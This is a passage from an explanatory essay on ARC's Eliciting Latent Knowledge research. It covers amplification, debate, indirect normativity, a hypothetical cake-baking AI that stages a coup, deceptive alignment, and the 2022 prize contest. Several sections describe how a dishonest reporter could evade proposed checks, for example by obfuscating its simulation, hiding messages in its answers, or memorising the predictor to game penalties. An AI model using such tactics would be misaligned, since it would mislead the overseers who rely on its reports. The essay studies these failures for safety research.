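In the game, the builder uses imitative generalization to find the change to the human net that lets people, helped by AI assistants, best predict the vault's footage. The search may use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would have. An operator with the new net then runs the vault and labels the episodes. If this works, people get the best net that this much computation can find, rather than the best one that the assistants can explain with the same computation. A reporter limited to what science could explain then gets some labels wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider the method even more speculative than debate and amplification, but again assume that its technical problems have solutions.

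The builder hopes that the new net will add to what people know about things such as transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. In the worst case, the best net contains neither concept. People could use it to predict every pixel of the footage and still be unable to say where the diamond is. The net might also keep the names but attach them to different things, which would be worse if the labellers didn't notice.

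The human prior offers some protection, because people will find a net without diamonds hard to believe. But the prior enters the score only once, while every observation adds to the fit, so with enough data a small advantage in prediction outweighs almost any initial disbelief. If the net without diamonds gives each observation a 1% higher probability, it gains $\log 1.01 \approx 0.00995$ per observation, or about 9,950 over a million of them. That is enough to make up for a prior probability $10^{4321}$ times smaller.

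The breaker hasn't won yet, because people already have the new net and can watch how it makes its predictions, so they don't need to rediscover it by doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns the simulation into video. Without the code, civilisation might have taken tens of thousands of years to work out the rules. With it, people could watch themselves walking around on screen, and the right answer might "click into place", perhaps letting them work out within a few years which parts of the simulation correspond to which everyday things.

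Developers might then turn whatever makes the right answer recognisable into a loss function for training a reporter. To do that, they would need to say how people recognise the right correspondence in any net they might receive. Nobody would have time to carry out the full procedure for every model, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to be convinced that a team of people, or a tree of debate or amplification, could do it given enough time. They had no such procedure. A person with AI assistants still has to work out whether the diamond is in the room by looking at a net that predicts extremely well, and a reporter trained on that person's answers may again simulate them.

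### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues call the remaining case of ELK ontology identification. The trained model predicts by inference in a probabilistic model of the world that corresponds in some way to the human model, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with taking an interest in the problem long before they did. That earlier work was often about how an agent should carry its goals over to a new picture of the world, and it focused more on the borderline cases that ARC set aside.

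The standard example is a mismatch in physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might think in terms of today's particle physics while the AI thinks in terms of vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for building simple examples but not very likely. If one did occur, they would expect ordinary science to work unusually well, because people could track how the atoms make up the objects.

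A mismatch can also run the other way. An AI might forecast the long-term future using alien principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs or wishes. It could still predict what people will say, so a reporter that only predicts what people would believe could do well without translating anything.

Christiano and colleagues worried most about mismatches too messy to describe as a higher or lower level of detail. They pointed to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some internal computations but could not recognise many others. These models might mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. Some of their computations might also have no short explanation, and the models might become harder to understand as they pass human ability. The less a model's computation resembles human thinking, the harder it is to tell whether its words express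 its own conclusions or a prediction of what a person would say.

Sometimes the human concept is wrong. Suppose the people asking questions think that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Christiano and colleagues would not reject a method over its answers about miasma, because the idea is too vague for a clearly right answer. They would still prefer the AI to report miasma if a virus made ten guests ill after a party, since something real produces the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist had instead used the guest list to poison everyone on it, the AI should say that it wasn't miasma.

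Christiano came to ontology identification through a more ominous worry, that gradient descent would produce a competent agent that chooses actions for their consequences. He hoped to learn what such an agent knows without also getting the agent and its aims. In an easy case he described to Filan, an AI system starts with some facts, applies rules to derive new ones, and then uses them to pick an action that will get its reward button pressed. Developers could keep the facts and rules but replace the step that picks the action. If the facts are in a language people can follow, amplification or debate can supervise the reasoning, because someone who has seen the facts from the first $n-1$ steps can judge a proposed fact at step $n$ much better.

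This fails if the system thinks about atoms while people think about cats and dogs. Such a system can easily find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it cannot directly search for the one that makes people happy. It can hold a conversation about happiness because it can predict what people say, but a search based on those predictions will return actions that make people look happy on camera. Christiano argued in 2020 that an agent whose goal happens to fit its own model doesn't have this difficulty. People who obtained that agent's model of the world could neither use it well nor tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

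Christiano and colleagues began with ontology identification because it looked like the base case, on which a solution to ELK's other difficulties would build. They were very uncertain whether it made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. They also name learned optimisation, in which the model itself runs a search or trains a smaller model as part of its work. The smaller model may have knowledge of its own, so the same problem arises again inside the larger model.

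### Which assumptions carry the argument

All of these counterexamples depend on ARC's worst-case standard, but they depend on competitiveness to different degrees.

| Source of labels | What has to be possible for it to fail | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| an operator's own tricks | the predictor has a concept that people lack | almost none |
| people with AI assistants | some knowledge costs more to explain than to learn | decisive |
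| imitative generalization | the best model of the world drops human concepts | large, because people might find the correspondence given enough time |

It is hard to dispute that the operator's labels fail. An operator can't knowingly use a fact that no human has discovered, and a model that predicts the world better than people do has probably picked up some such facts. The argument about AI assistants is much more open to dispute. It rests on the protein comparison and the lack of any reason to expect the two kinds of learning to keep pace, with no measurement of the resources either kind requires.

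ARC concedes in a note that a builder might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The rules of the game allow such an argument, and it would undermine the counterexample. ARC didn't see how to make it, because the breaker can answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could have learnt some fact by some method, and the builder has no way to expose a contradiction. The argument would also have to show that science can do this with a similar amount of computation, since an explanation that takes a thousand times as much is no help to a developer with competitors. ARC's conclusion here depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Someone who thinks that safety methods should be presumed adequate until shown otherwise could look at the same evidence and keep amplification.

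A defender could also accept the need for more computation. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a LessWrong post, objects that ARC's only real complaint about the two schemes is that they need a lot of computation, where its author had expected a fundamental flaw. The post says that a well-designed scheme would insist on enough computation for a reliable reporter. It adds that competitiveness makes little sense in the vault story, because an owner who wants to keep a diamond doesn't care whether someone else has a cheaper vault. In a comic scene at a yacht party, a SmartVault owner admits to having lost the diamond, and friends recall their warnings and the debate-based model that cost five times as much.

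That is a fair reading of the step about AI assistants, and it narrows the conclusion. Debate and amplification fail there because they are uncompetitive, which may not matter to a buyer who can afford the extra computation. The post acknowledges that cost could matter a great deal if leading AI companies are racing one another. A diamond owner who makes a mistake loses one diamond, but a company that trains the cheaper, unaligned system may endanger everyone else, including those who paid for the safe one. The cost objection is therefore much weaker if governments or the companies themselves can make everyone use the more expensive method.

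The same post suggests using debate to train the AI that operates the vault, not just its reporter. Two systems would argue over each proposed series of actions, and a human judge would choose. Christiano and colleagues had also noted that the procedure with AI assistants could in practice produce an aligned AI to run the vault in place of the human operator. This avoids the gap between what the predictor knows and what the overseer can learn, because nobody trains a predictor that learns more than the overseer can. But the resulting AI is limited to what people and their assistants could work out. If gradient descent learns some useful things more efficiently, an unaligned AI trained on the same budget will perform better.

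*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, with a weaker model judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, provided that the judge was above a certain level of ability. This held for pairs of models from Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. The result supports the claim that debate can make an overseer better, which ARC had already granted for the sake of argument. The experiments didn't test whether such an overseer can keep up with everything a model learns from data.

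Developers may also not need incomprehensible models of the whole world. Gradient descent might be worth using only for well-defined parts of it, such as transistors or proteins, while people keep a broad picture that they understand. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside because they were preparing for the case where AI systems quickly build broad, useful and incomprehensible models. If the hope proved right, the argument about human concepts would be much weaker, because a narrow model of proteins can replace what people think about proteins without changing what they mean by "diamond".

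Finally, a stronger overseer may still miss tampering even if it doesn't need to know everything the predictor knows. ARC asks only whether things are as they seem, and most of what a predictor learns has no bearing on that. But a single gap in the overseer's knowledge that allows undetected tampering may be enough for the vault's search to settle on a plan that uses it. Such gaps matter more than they would by chance, because a more powerful search is more likely to find one. How serious the problem is depends on how often capable models have the knowledge that would fill such a gap, and how much more work it would take to explain it.

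## The place left for amplification in the new plan

An overseer who can't discover everything a model knows may still be good at weighing facts from elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues kept amplification for roughly this job. In the plan they sketched in ARC's report, a search finds the knowledge a powerful AI would have had, ELK makes it understandable, and a human with AI assistants judges what to do with it.

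### An AI that bakes cakes

They illustrate the plan with what they call a silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake delicious cakes. An AI named Cakey bakes cakes and gets a score from 1 to 10 for each one. Cakey is the unaligned benchmark. Once it is intelligent enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake 10 forever.

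The developers want the skills and knowledge Cakey would have picked up in training, but without a system that pursues cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Use imitative generalization to find instructions that let an amplified human bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. Use ELK to make opaque instructions intelligible. The most helpful instruction might be to run a certain physics simulation, which leads to superb cakes but doesn't show which parts of the simulation are people or whether they are alive.
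3. Have an amplified human, who now has both the model of the world and a translation of it, score predicted futures.
4. Train a reward model to reproduce the scores, and use it to train a new system, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

Cakes stand for any result that developers might reward. A reader asked how people could use Cakey's knowledge if nobody ever trains Cakey. The search in step 1 is supposed to provide that knowledge by optimising the instructions people receive instead of an agent's parameters. If the search works, people get a model of the world as good as Cakey's without Cakey's goal.

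Amplification appears in steps 1 and 3, where AI assistants help people apply the instructions and judge the futures. Its role is smaller than in 2018, when the amplified team was the model's only source of answers. In the new plan, the search can also bring in knowledge that the team couldn't work out. This addresses Christiano's 2020 objection to amplification only if ELK can translate what the search finds.

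Christiano and colleagues thought this translation was much of the plan's difficulty. They acknowledged many potential problems in every step, and reached their view by going through the more obvious hard cases. Their view also depends on scoring being fairly easy. If scoring a future required a full theory of human values, step 3 could be as hard as step 2. They believed scoring required only mundane, unambiguous facts, so they could set aside many questions that alignment theorists study, such as how to define agency or which decision theory an AI should follow.

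### Choosing a delegate one day at a time

Christiano wrote, in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, that ELK never tries to answer questions like how good a future is. So the plan can't use ELK to score futures in the obvious way, by asking the AI how good they are. People couldn't always judge for themselves either. To decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, for example, they might need concepts that nobody has yet.

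The plan therefore relies on indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good instead of a description of it. Christiano (2012) had tried to specify such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not consider it an adequate solution, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The goal amounted to a program that would output the value of an outcome if it ran for an extremely long time. Christiano later worried that an AI might be able to gain power but not to reason about such an abstract definition. The program also relied on the decisions of hypothetical people whose lives were very unlike those of real people.

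The 2021 version is about people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI. Suppose an AI is comparing plans that lead to different possible worlds. Most of these worlds contain someone the user could hand later decisions to, usually the user a day older. Through ELK, the user learns that this older self will have eaten if the AI locks the door tonight and will have missed a meal if it doesn't, and so prefers the self who has eaten.

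$H_1$ then picks a favourite delegate, $H_2$, from the same set of possible worlds. As $H_1$ doesn't exist yet, $M$ has to predict the choice. $H_2$ picks $H_3$, and so on for a long time, until $M$ takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all the people in these worlds, and $U_h(h')$ is how much $h$ would like to leave decisions to $h'$, then

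$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{P}} U_{H_t}(h).$$

Because outcomes are uncertain, people would choose between probability distributions over delegates. The next distribution would be the one that a random member of the current distribution rates highest on average. Averaging different people's preferences raises problems that Christiano and colleagues thought were solvable but left open.

Each person in the chain has to look only one step ahead. Today's user needs to know whether tomorrow's user is fed, unhurt and still the same person, but can leave questions about alien life to a much later delegate who has had time to learn and think. In a world that is going well, it is clear whether people are alive and healthy, and if that has become debatable, something has already gone wrong. The plan can therefore make do with narrow elicitation.

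The AI has to keep people safe, gain influence they can use later, and understand that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. It doesn't have to foresee in detail what the later delegates will want. An unaligned AI that seeks power has to reason in a similar way about future copies of itself, which will use the resources it gathers now. Christiano and colleagues therefore hoped that an equally capable aligned AI could reason this way about people.

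One danger is that the AI may find it easier to make future people content with anything than to gain resources in a competitive economy. Under the plan, people in one possible future evaluate a different one, using the AI's honest predictions about it, so the AI gains nothing by making people in the evaluated future easy to please.

### Where a debate bottoms out

The user comparing two delegates might overlook something important, so Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that two powerful AI systems could debate which delegate the user should choose. The debate ultimately depends on ELK, because each debater eventually has to justify its predictions by putting questions to $M$. In the 2018 proposal for debate, the judge could settle the last point directly, but here that point may concern a future the judge cannot inspect.

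Suppose one debater recommends $H_1$ because the locked door keeps a burglar out. The other answers that the burglar is already inside, and that the person eating breakfast on tomorrow's footage is an actor. The judge can follow this and see that the decision depends on whether that person is really the user. A direct translator would report an actor, but a human simulator would report the user, because anyone watching the footage would believe that. With the human simulator, the user would hand the decision to an impostor even if both debaters argued honestly from the answers they received and the judge weighed every point correctly.

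In this plan, debate and amplification organise the judgements, and ELK supplies the facts those judgements rest on. Better debaters would ask more searching questions, but they would still need true answers. Honest answers wouldn't be enough on their own, since somebody also has to decide which questions matter and how to weigh a missed meal against an unlocked door.

ELK may also need amplification during training. A sufficiently sophisticated AI that checks the reporter's labels for mistakes might learn to make people doubt correct labels as well as wrong ones. Christiano and colleagues imagined training this AI by amplification or debate to prevent that.

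Amplification might also have a future without ELK. Christiano and colleagues described the hope that developers could train only weaker systems, using methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling, and that these systems could help solve alignment before anyone builds stronger ones. ARC preferred not to depend on this, because AI might progress too fast or developers might fail to coordinate. But its researchers thought that knowing where ELK fails would show how far to trust such methods, so work on ELK could help amplification even if they never solved ELK.

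### A model that behaves well only in training

If all four steps went perfectly, the developers would have a reward they would be happy for an AI to maximise, which would solve outer alignment. The system they train on that reward might still learn a different goal, like the agent in the maze that went for red things instead of doors. In the worst case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the system behaves well in training because this serves its own aims, and seeks power once it is in use.

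Christiano and colleagues believed that the techniques needed for ELK would probably apply directly to deceptive alignment. In both problems, developers want an honest model (a reporter in ELK, an agent in deceptive alignment) but may get a dishonest one with the same loss, so they need some further pressure in training that favours the honest model. Christiano and colleagues also suggested using imitative generalization to learn what the agent knows without learning the agent itself.

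The comparison shows why the reward doesn't favour one model over the other in either case, but a method that separates two reporters may not also separate two agents. A human simulator has to work out what people would believe, and a penalty might detect or discourage that work. But a deceptive agent might understand the world in the same way as an honest one and differ mainly in what it does when it gets a chance to seize power. Learning what an agent knows without training the agent would avoid this difficulty in step 1, but step 4 still trains a system to maximise a reward, and that system needs its own protection.

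ARC still connected the two problems after it changed its methods. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the report's approaches to ELK, but hoped that explanations of a network's behaviour would help both with ELK and with keeping models aligned on unfamiliar inputs. In a newer overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher thinks that a working method for detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons would solve deceptive alignment, but has no idea how to specify one and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

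### Assumptions without an argument

Christiano and colleagues stated but did not defend several assumptions that the scoring procedure needs. One is that an AI can easily keep people safe while it gains influence. Another is that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly see to basic needs and wait for later generations to decide what is good. Both are versions of the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano's worst-case rules allow. If protecting people took a lot of resources in a conflict between AI systems, an aligned AI would have to become less competitive to do it.

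The long chain of delegates adds its own risk because small mistakes can build up. If each daily choice had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible error, for example, the chance of getting through ten years, or 3,650 choices, without one would be $0.999^{3650}$, or about 3%. Christiano and colleagues considered this kind of risk essentially inevitable, because people already shape who they will be tomorrow by what they do today, and nobody checks the whole sequence in advance. This is a fair reply to the charge that the plan creates the problem, but it gives no reason to expect the chain to end well.

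The plan also needs $M$ to answer conditional questions, such as what the user would say next week if $M$ took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this was reasonable to ask, and found it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment discussions, replied that an AI can seek power by predicting only the likely futures, while a chain of delegates might lead to people in very unlikely ones. Christiano answered that he meant delegates very similar to the people who would actually exist.

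Dai also asked how a distant delegate, busy with their own life, would judge what the AI should do today. Christiano proposed that delegates would say only what they wanted for their own future. If the AI couldn't provide it, $M$ would search for an earlier action that left the AI better able to do so. He admitted that the strong form of this probably couldn't work. People who realised that something in their past had gone wrong might keep quiet about it, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different world in which they never exist.

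ARC's remedy for subtle manipulation is to distrust a conclusion that a person reaches in only one of many possible futures. Dai also pointed out that this would seem to reject a friend's good argument along with a manipulative advertisement. Christiano agreed that the remedy would block anything that greatly changed a person's values unless the person specifically wanted it. He left people to tell helpful arguments from harmful ones themselves, perhaps by reflecting apart from each other or talking only to those they trust.

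Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted the human judgement that the scheme relies on. An AI that searches for highly rated plans may tend to find ones that people misjudge even when they know the facts. Honest answers don't help, because the mistake is in how people evaluate them. Christiano asked for a concrete case in which such a mistake would be catastrophic. Steiner was confident that some existed but didn't describe one. The scheme deals with this problem only by assuming that the people involved are basically reasonable.

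This part of the plan has had little work since. In the newer overview, the ARC researcher still favours a local version of indirect normativity, in which the AI keeps users safe and leaves hard questions to their future selves. The researcher describes the question of what a model should be aligned to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expects it to be years before ARC can test its techniques for this. The overview's list of five ingredients that ARC needs doesn't include amplification.

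## Attempts to train an honest reporter

If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, the labels can't distinguish them. Training then has to select the direct translator by some other feature, such as its size, its speed or the way it reaches its answers. Christiano, ARC and outside contestants looked for such a feature in 2021 and 2022.

### Making the honest model pay for itself

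In 2021, before ARC's report, Christiano worked on a version of the problem in which the model already contains a detailed picture of the people who label its data. Suppose it is given several days of video and asked whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To answer as the labellers would, it only has to look up its prediction of what they will write. To answer honestly, it needs rules that connect the picture to English, and specifying those rules takes more information than specifying the lookup.

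Christiano gave illustrative numbers for this. The model of the world takes about a trillion bits. The honest answering rules add 10,000 bits, and the rule "say what the labellers would say" adds 1,000. If training favours the shortest description, it will produce the dishonest model, which is 9,000 bits shorter.

His idea was to make the rules about English do a second job. Anyone who knows how people use words correctly already knows a good deal about people, so a model that contains the rules should need less information to describe the labellers. The algorithm trains a model with two answering parts, or heads, and fills in its parameters in two stages:

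1. Specify both heads and half of the model of the world, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits.
2. Fill in the rest, including the people, on condition that the two heads agree on the training questions. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible descriptions of people has them using English correctly, the condition supplies 10,000 bits for free. This stage costs $N/2 - 10{,}000$ bits.

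The total is $N + 1{,}000$ bits, the same as for the dishonest model. To break the tie, Christiano added a more careful labelling process that uses extra recordings, several witnesses and AI assistance. The training data now include some episodes that ordinary labellers get wrong and the careful process gets right. The first head must fit all the data, while the two heads need to agree only where ordinary labellers are right. Christiano supposed that predicting the careful process would take 2,000 bits.

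| First head | Second head | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | predicts ordinary labellers | 11,000 | 10,000 | $N$ + 1,000 |
| honest | predicts careful labellers | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N$ + 2,000 |
| predicts careful labellers | the same | 2,000 | 0 | $N$ + 2,000 |
| predicts careful labellers | predicts ordinary labellers | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 (assumed) | over $N$ + 1,000 |

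A first head that predicts ordinary labellers doesn't fit the data, so the simplest remaining model has an honest first head. Christiano admitted that the argument required some heroic assumptions and doubted that the details would last. ARC's report kept a third part of the proposal, which penalises only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative. In the discussion under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that he thought this part still had a lot of problems too.

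A follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, shows why success would not have been enough. It defines how an ideal human reasoner would answer a question $q$ after making observations $\omega$:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q, P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

Here $s$ is a possible history of the world in human terms, $O(s)$ is what a person would observe in it, and Answer turns the resulting probabilities into English. The 2021 techniques might train a model to give this ideal answer instead of a real person's rougher one. But the ideal reasoner has only human concepts, so it would miss the memory fault just as ARC's improved human simulator does. The bit-counting also relied on the assumption that the dishonest head reuses the model's representation of people, which ARC dropped in its report.

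### Small, fast and early

In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties on the reporter itself. Each adds a term $R$ to what training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{errors on the training questions} + \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, both reporters make no errors, so training keeps whichever has the smaller $R$.

One choice of $R$ is the reporter's complexity, measured for instance by the sum of its squared parameters. A human simulator must contain everything a person believes about how the world works, plus a method of inference. A direct translator needs only definitions of things like diamonds and robbers in terms of the predictor's variables. Developers could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, because the translator would then need only a few definitions while the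 simulator would still need the whole human model.

But the size of the simulator depends only on the human model, while the translator's definitions can grow with the predictor. In Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example, the translator has to store an object's whole pattern of cells to recognise it, so a pattern with a thousand times as many cells takes a thousand times as much storage. The rules people use for how objects move and collide grow more slowly, so the simulator is the smaller program once the objects are large enough.

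The second penalty is on computing time. The simulator has to run human inference over a whole scene to answer one question, while the translator might just look the answer up. But a large predictor can again make the translator the slower of the two, because with $10^{13}$ variables the translator may have to check a great many of them to answer even a simple question. The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while a simulator that does the best inference it can has to start again.

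This helps only if the training questions require hard inference. An encrypted message would be very hard for the simulator to read, but the predictor might not be able to read it either, in which case the translator would have no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some cleverly chosen set of questions would make honesty the fastest policy.

The third penalty targets reporters that rely on facts the predictor computes late. Suppose the predictor simulates events in order. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and some time later the screen rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has simulated it. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person watching will believe. To apply the penalty, developers give the reporter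 only the random inputs from which the predictor's state is computed and penalize all the computation it does from there, so relying on late facts brings a larger penalty than relying on early ones.

What people will believe about the diamond can also be settled before its fate is. A careful robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber later takes it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it and then declare the diamond safe in the cases that matter, when the camera hides a theft.

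### A reporter that fits only one predictor

A translator is like a dictionary for a particular predictor. To find the diamond, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which makes sense only if the predictor happens to store the diamond's position that way. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor. The fourth penalty therefore grows with the number of predictors for which a reporter gives sensible answers.

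This returns to Christiano's idea of using the same information twice. If the translator contains a lot of information about the predictor's internal structure, its parameters can help to specify the predictor, and the two together may take fewer bits to describe than the predictor and a simulator. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the simulator 500 and the translator 5,000. If all 5,000 of the translator's bits can be reused to describe the predictor, the predictor and the honest translator together take 1,000,000 bits, while the predictor and the dishonest simulator take 1,000,500.

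A bad reporter can defeat the penalty by memorising the predictor. Before each question, it runs a few random checks on the predictor. It outputs nonsense if the predictor isn't the one it memorised, and otherwise simulates a person. It then works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score. Memorising a million bits would make the reporter very complex, but some predictors are huge when run and still have short descriptions, such as a simulation of many atoms that obey the same few laws. If the description takes only 1,000 bits, the dishonest pair needs 1,500, while the honest pair still needs at least the translator's 5,000.

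### Contradictions across episodes

The fifth penalty compares the reporter's answers across many episodes. A human simulator treats each episode separately and gives whatever account best fits that footage, so its accounts may contradict each other. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Over some set of episodes, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

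In episodes with some innocent-looking feature $X$, such as the actions that trigger the memory fault, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People notice $X$ but don't find it suspicious, so they still put the chance at 1%. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of these episodes, while people predict 2%.

The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the interpretation from people. Someone who sees a safe-looking diamond has two explanations, equally unlikely beforehand, and gives each about 50%. The simulator's overall figure for tampering is therefore

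$$P_H(\text{tampering} \mid X, \text{looks safe}) \times P_{AI}(\text{looks safe} \mid X) = 50\% \times 50\% = 25\%.$$

It gives the same 25% to the vault having stopped the robber.

| Given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| tampering | 49% | 25% |
| vault stopped the robber | 1% | 25% |
| both | about 0.5% | about 0.25% |
| both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

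In the simulator's answers, the two events almost never occur together, and their correlation is about −0.3, compared with roughly zero in the translator's. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's probability of both events. Including the 50% chance that the diamond looks safe halves that figure, which slightly sharpens the contrast.) Both events can happen together in the vault, but the simulator's answers show a negative correlation because a person who has one explanation for the footage no longer needs the other.

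Developers could look for this pattern without understanding $X$ by running the predictor on many episodes, asking the reporter about tampering and about the diamond in each, and counting how often the answers coincide. If people had expected the diamond to look safe more often than it does, the correlation to look for would be positive, so developers would also have to establish whether people overestimate or underestimate how often it looks safe.

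Christiano and colleagues compare checking a reporter's answers for consistency across episodes to questioning two witnesses who can't confer. A single witness only needs the most convincing story, but two witnesses need a shared story that holds up whatever each is asked. In complexity theory, adding the second witness greatly increases what a weak judge can verify. A reporter that doesn't know which other episodes the developers will examine is in a similar position, and telling the truth may be the easiest way for it to stay consistent.

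A bad reporter can still appear consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it, and adjusts its answers to push those correlations in the opposite direction. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to find out would be slow. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human model has size $M$ and the predictor $10^{12}M$, a model of size $2M$ takes little compute to run repeatedly.

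A reader doubted that a model only twice the size of the human model would find most of the errors revealed by a predictor a trillion times larger. The respondent argued that the most suspicious correlations come from the largest disagreements, which even a slightly better model would notice. This is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but less so for an attack that only the full predictor understands. In the same exchange, the respondent conceded that if someone found a check on which honest answers always scored best, it wouldn't be clear how to extend the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues called their argument far from watertight.

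They also described what they would do if they had a powerful AI and almost no time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if even one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails is most likely to say what a person would have said, so an alarming answer should be taken seriously even if few reporters give it. This reasoning no longer holds if developers reward reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

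### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC offered outsiders prizes for better proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. A proposal earned a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so that ARC needed a new argument or a new pessimistic assumption to reject it. None of the winning proposals solved the problem. ARC was surprised by how many proposals converged on the same ideas, most of which it had already considered.

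One group of entries rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. The human simulator must give the same answer for two episodes with identical footage, even if only one has a real diamond. But a bad reporter can fake the variation by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, to pick one of the stories that a person would find compatible with the footage. Its answers then differ between the episodes for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

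Others tried to detect human simulation inside the reporter, for example by training a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes. ARC replied that a program can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it still does its job but nobody can adapt its parts for a different one. An obfuscated simulator could still be simpler and faster than a translator.

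About half of the prizes went to versions of a third idea, which was to reward a reporter if its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers don't help, but a reporter could earn the reward by hiding messages in its choice of words. Contestants proposed to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. The reporter could still hide messages in its claims about things the footage leaves open, such as the far side of the Moon or, in more realistic cases, whether there was tampering.

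Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly between similar situations. In a series of robberies, a screen could go up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it rises between two frames and nobody can see it. The events hardly change from one robbery to the next, but the human simulator's answer abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's internal states. However, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter would be penalized for correctly changing its answer.

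Abram Demski proposed editing the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer, rerunning the rest of the predictor's computation, and checking whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. This should work if the reporter reads the variable that stands for the diamond. A bad reporter can instead check one fixed part of the state for edits. It treats any edit there as an instruction to describe a world in which the new answer is true, and simulates what a person would say about that world. The test will edit that part of the state because doing so is the smallest change that produces the new answer.

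Three more prizes went to proposals for developing the reporter step by step as the predictor improves. An honest reporter for a simple predictor might need only a small update to work for a slightly better one. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that models that start honest will stay honest. But a predictor may develop a second way of modelling the world that at first has little influence on its forecasts. An honest reporter must then learn to translate all of the second model at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier.

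In another group of proposals, an additional model first compresses the predictor's state, keeping what is needed to answer questions and discarding what would reveal the footage. The Alignment Research Center admitted that this makes dishonest reporting harder. The ideal dishonest compression would involve listing every possible world, so the counterexample works only if there is an approximation that takes little computation.

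Most of these counterexamples depend on simulating a person being much simpler and faster than translating directly. Under ARC's worst-case rules, this only has to be possible, and it is possible if the predictor is large and alien enough. Nobody in the contest measured the complexity or speed of either method in a real network. Someone who expects capable models to use mostly human concepts has reason to think that direct translation is simple and fast, in which case several of the rejected penalties might work.

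### Contestants who disagreed

One entrant received an honourable mention for a proposal to penalise internal traces of human simulation, and thought the idea was more promising than the proposals ARC had broken. The entrant argued that a reporter's parameters might not look like a simulator, but that it would be harder for the reporter to run a simulation on real data without leaving traces in its activations. This is a reasonable hope for networks that training produces in practice, but it doesn't meet ARC's standard, because an obfuscated program can hide its intermediate steps as well as its design. The entrant had not fully checked the proposal against ARC's existing counterexamples.

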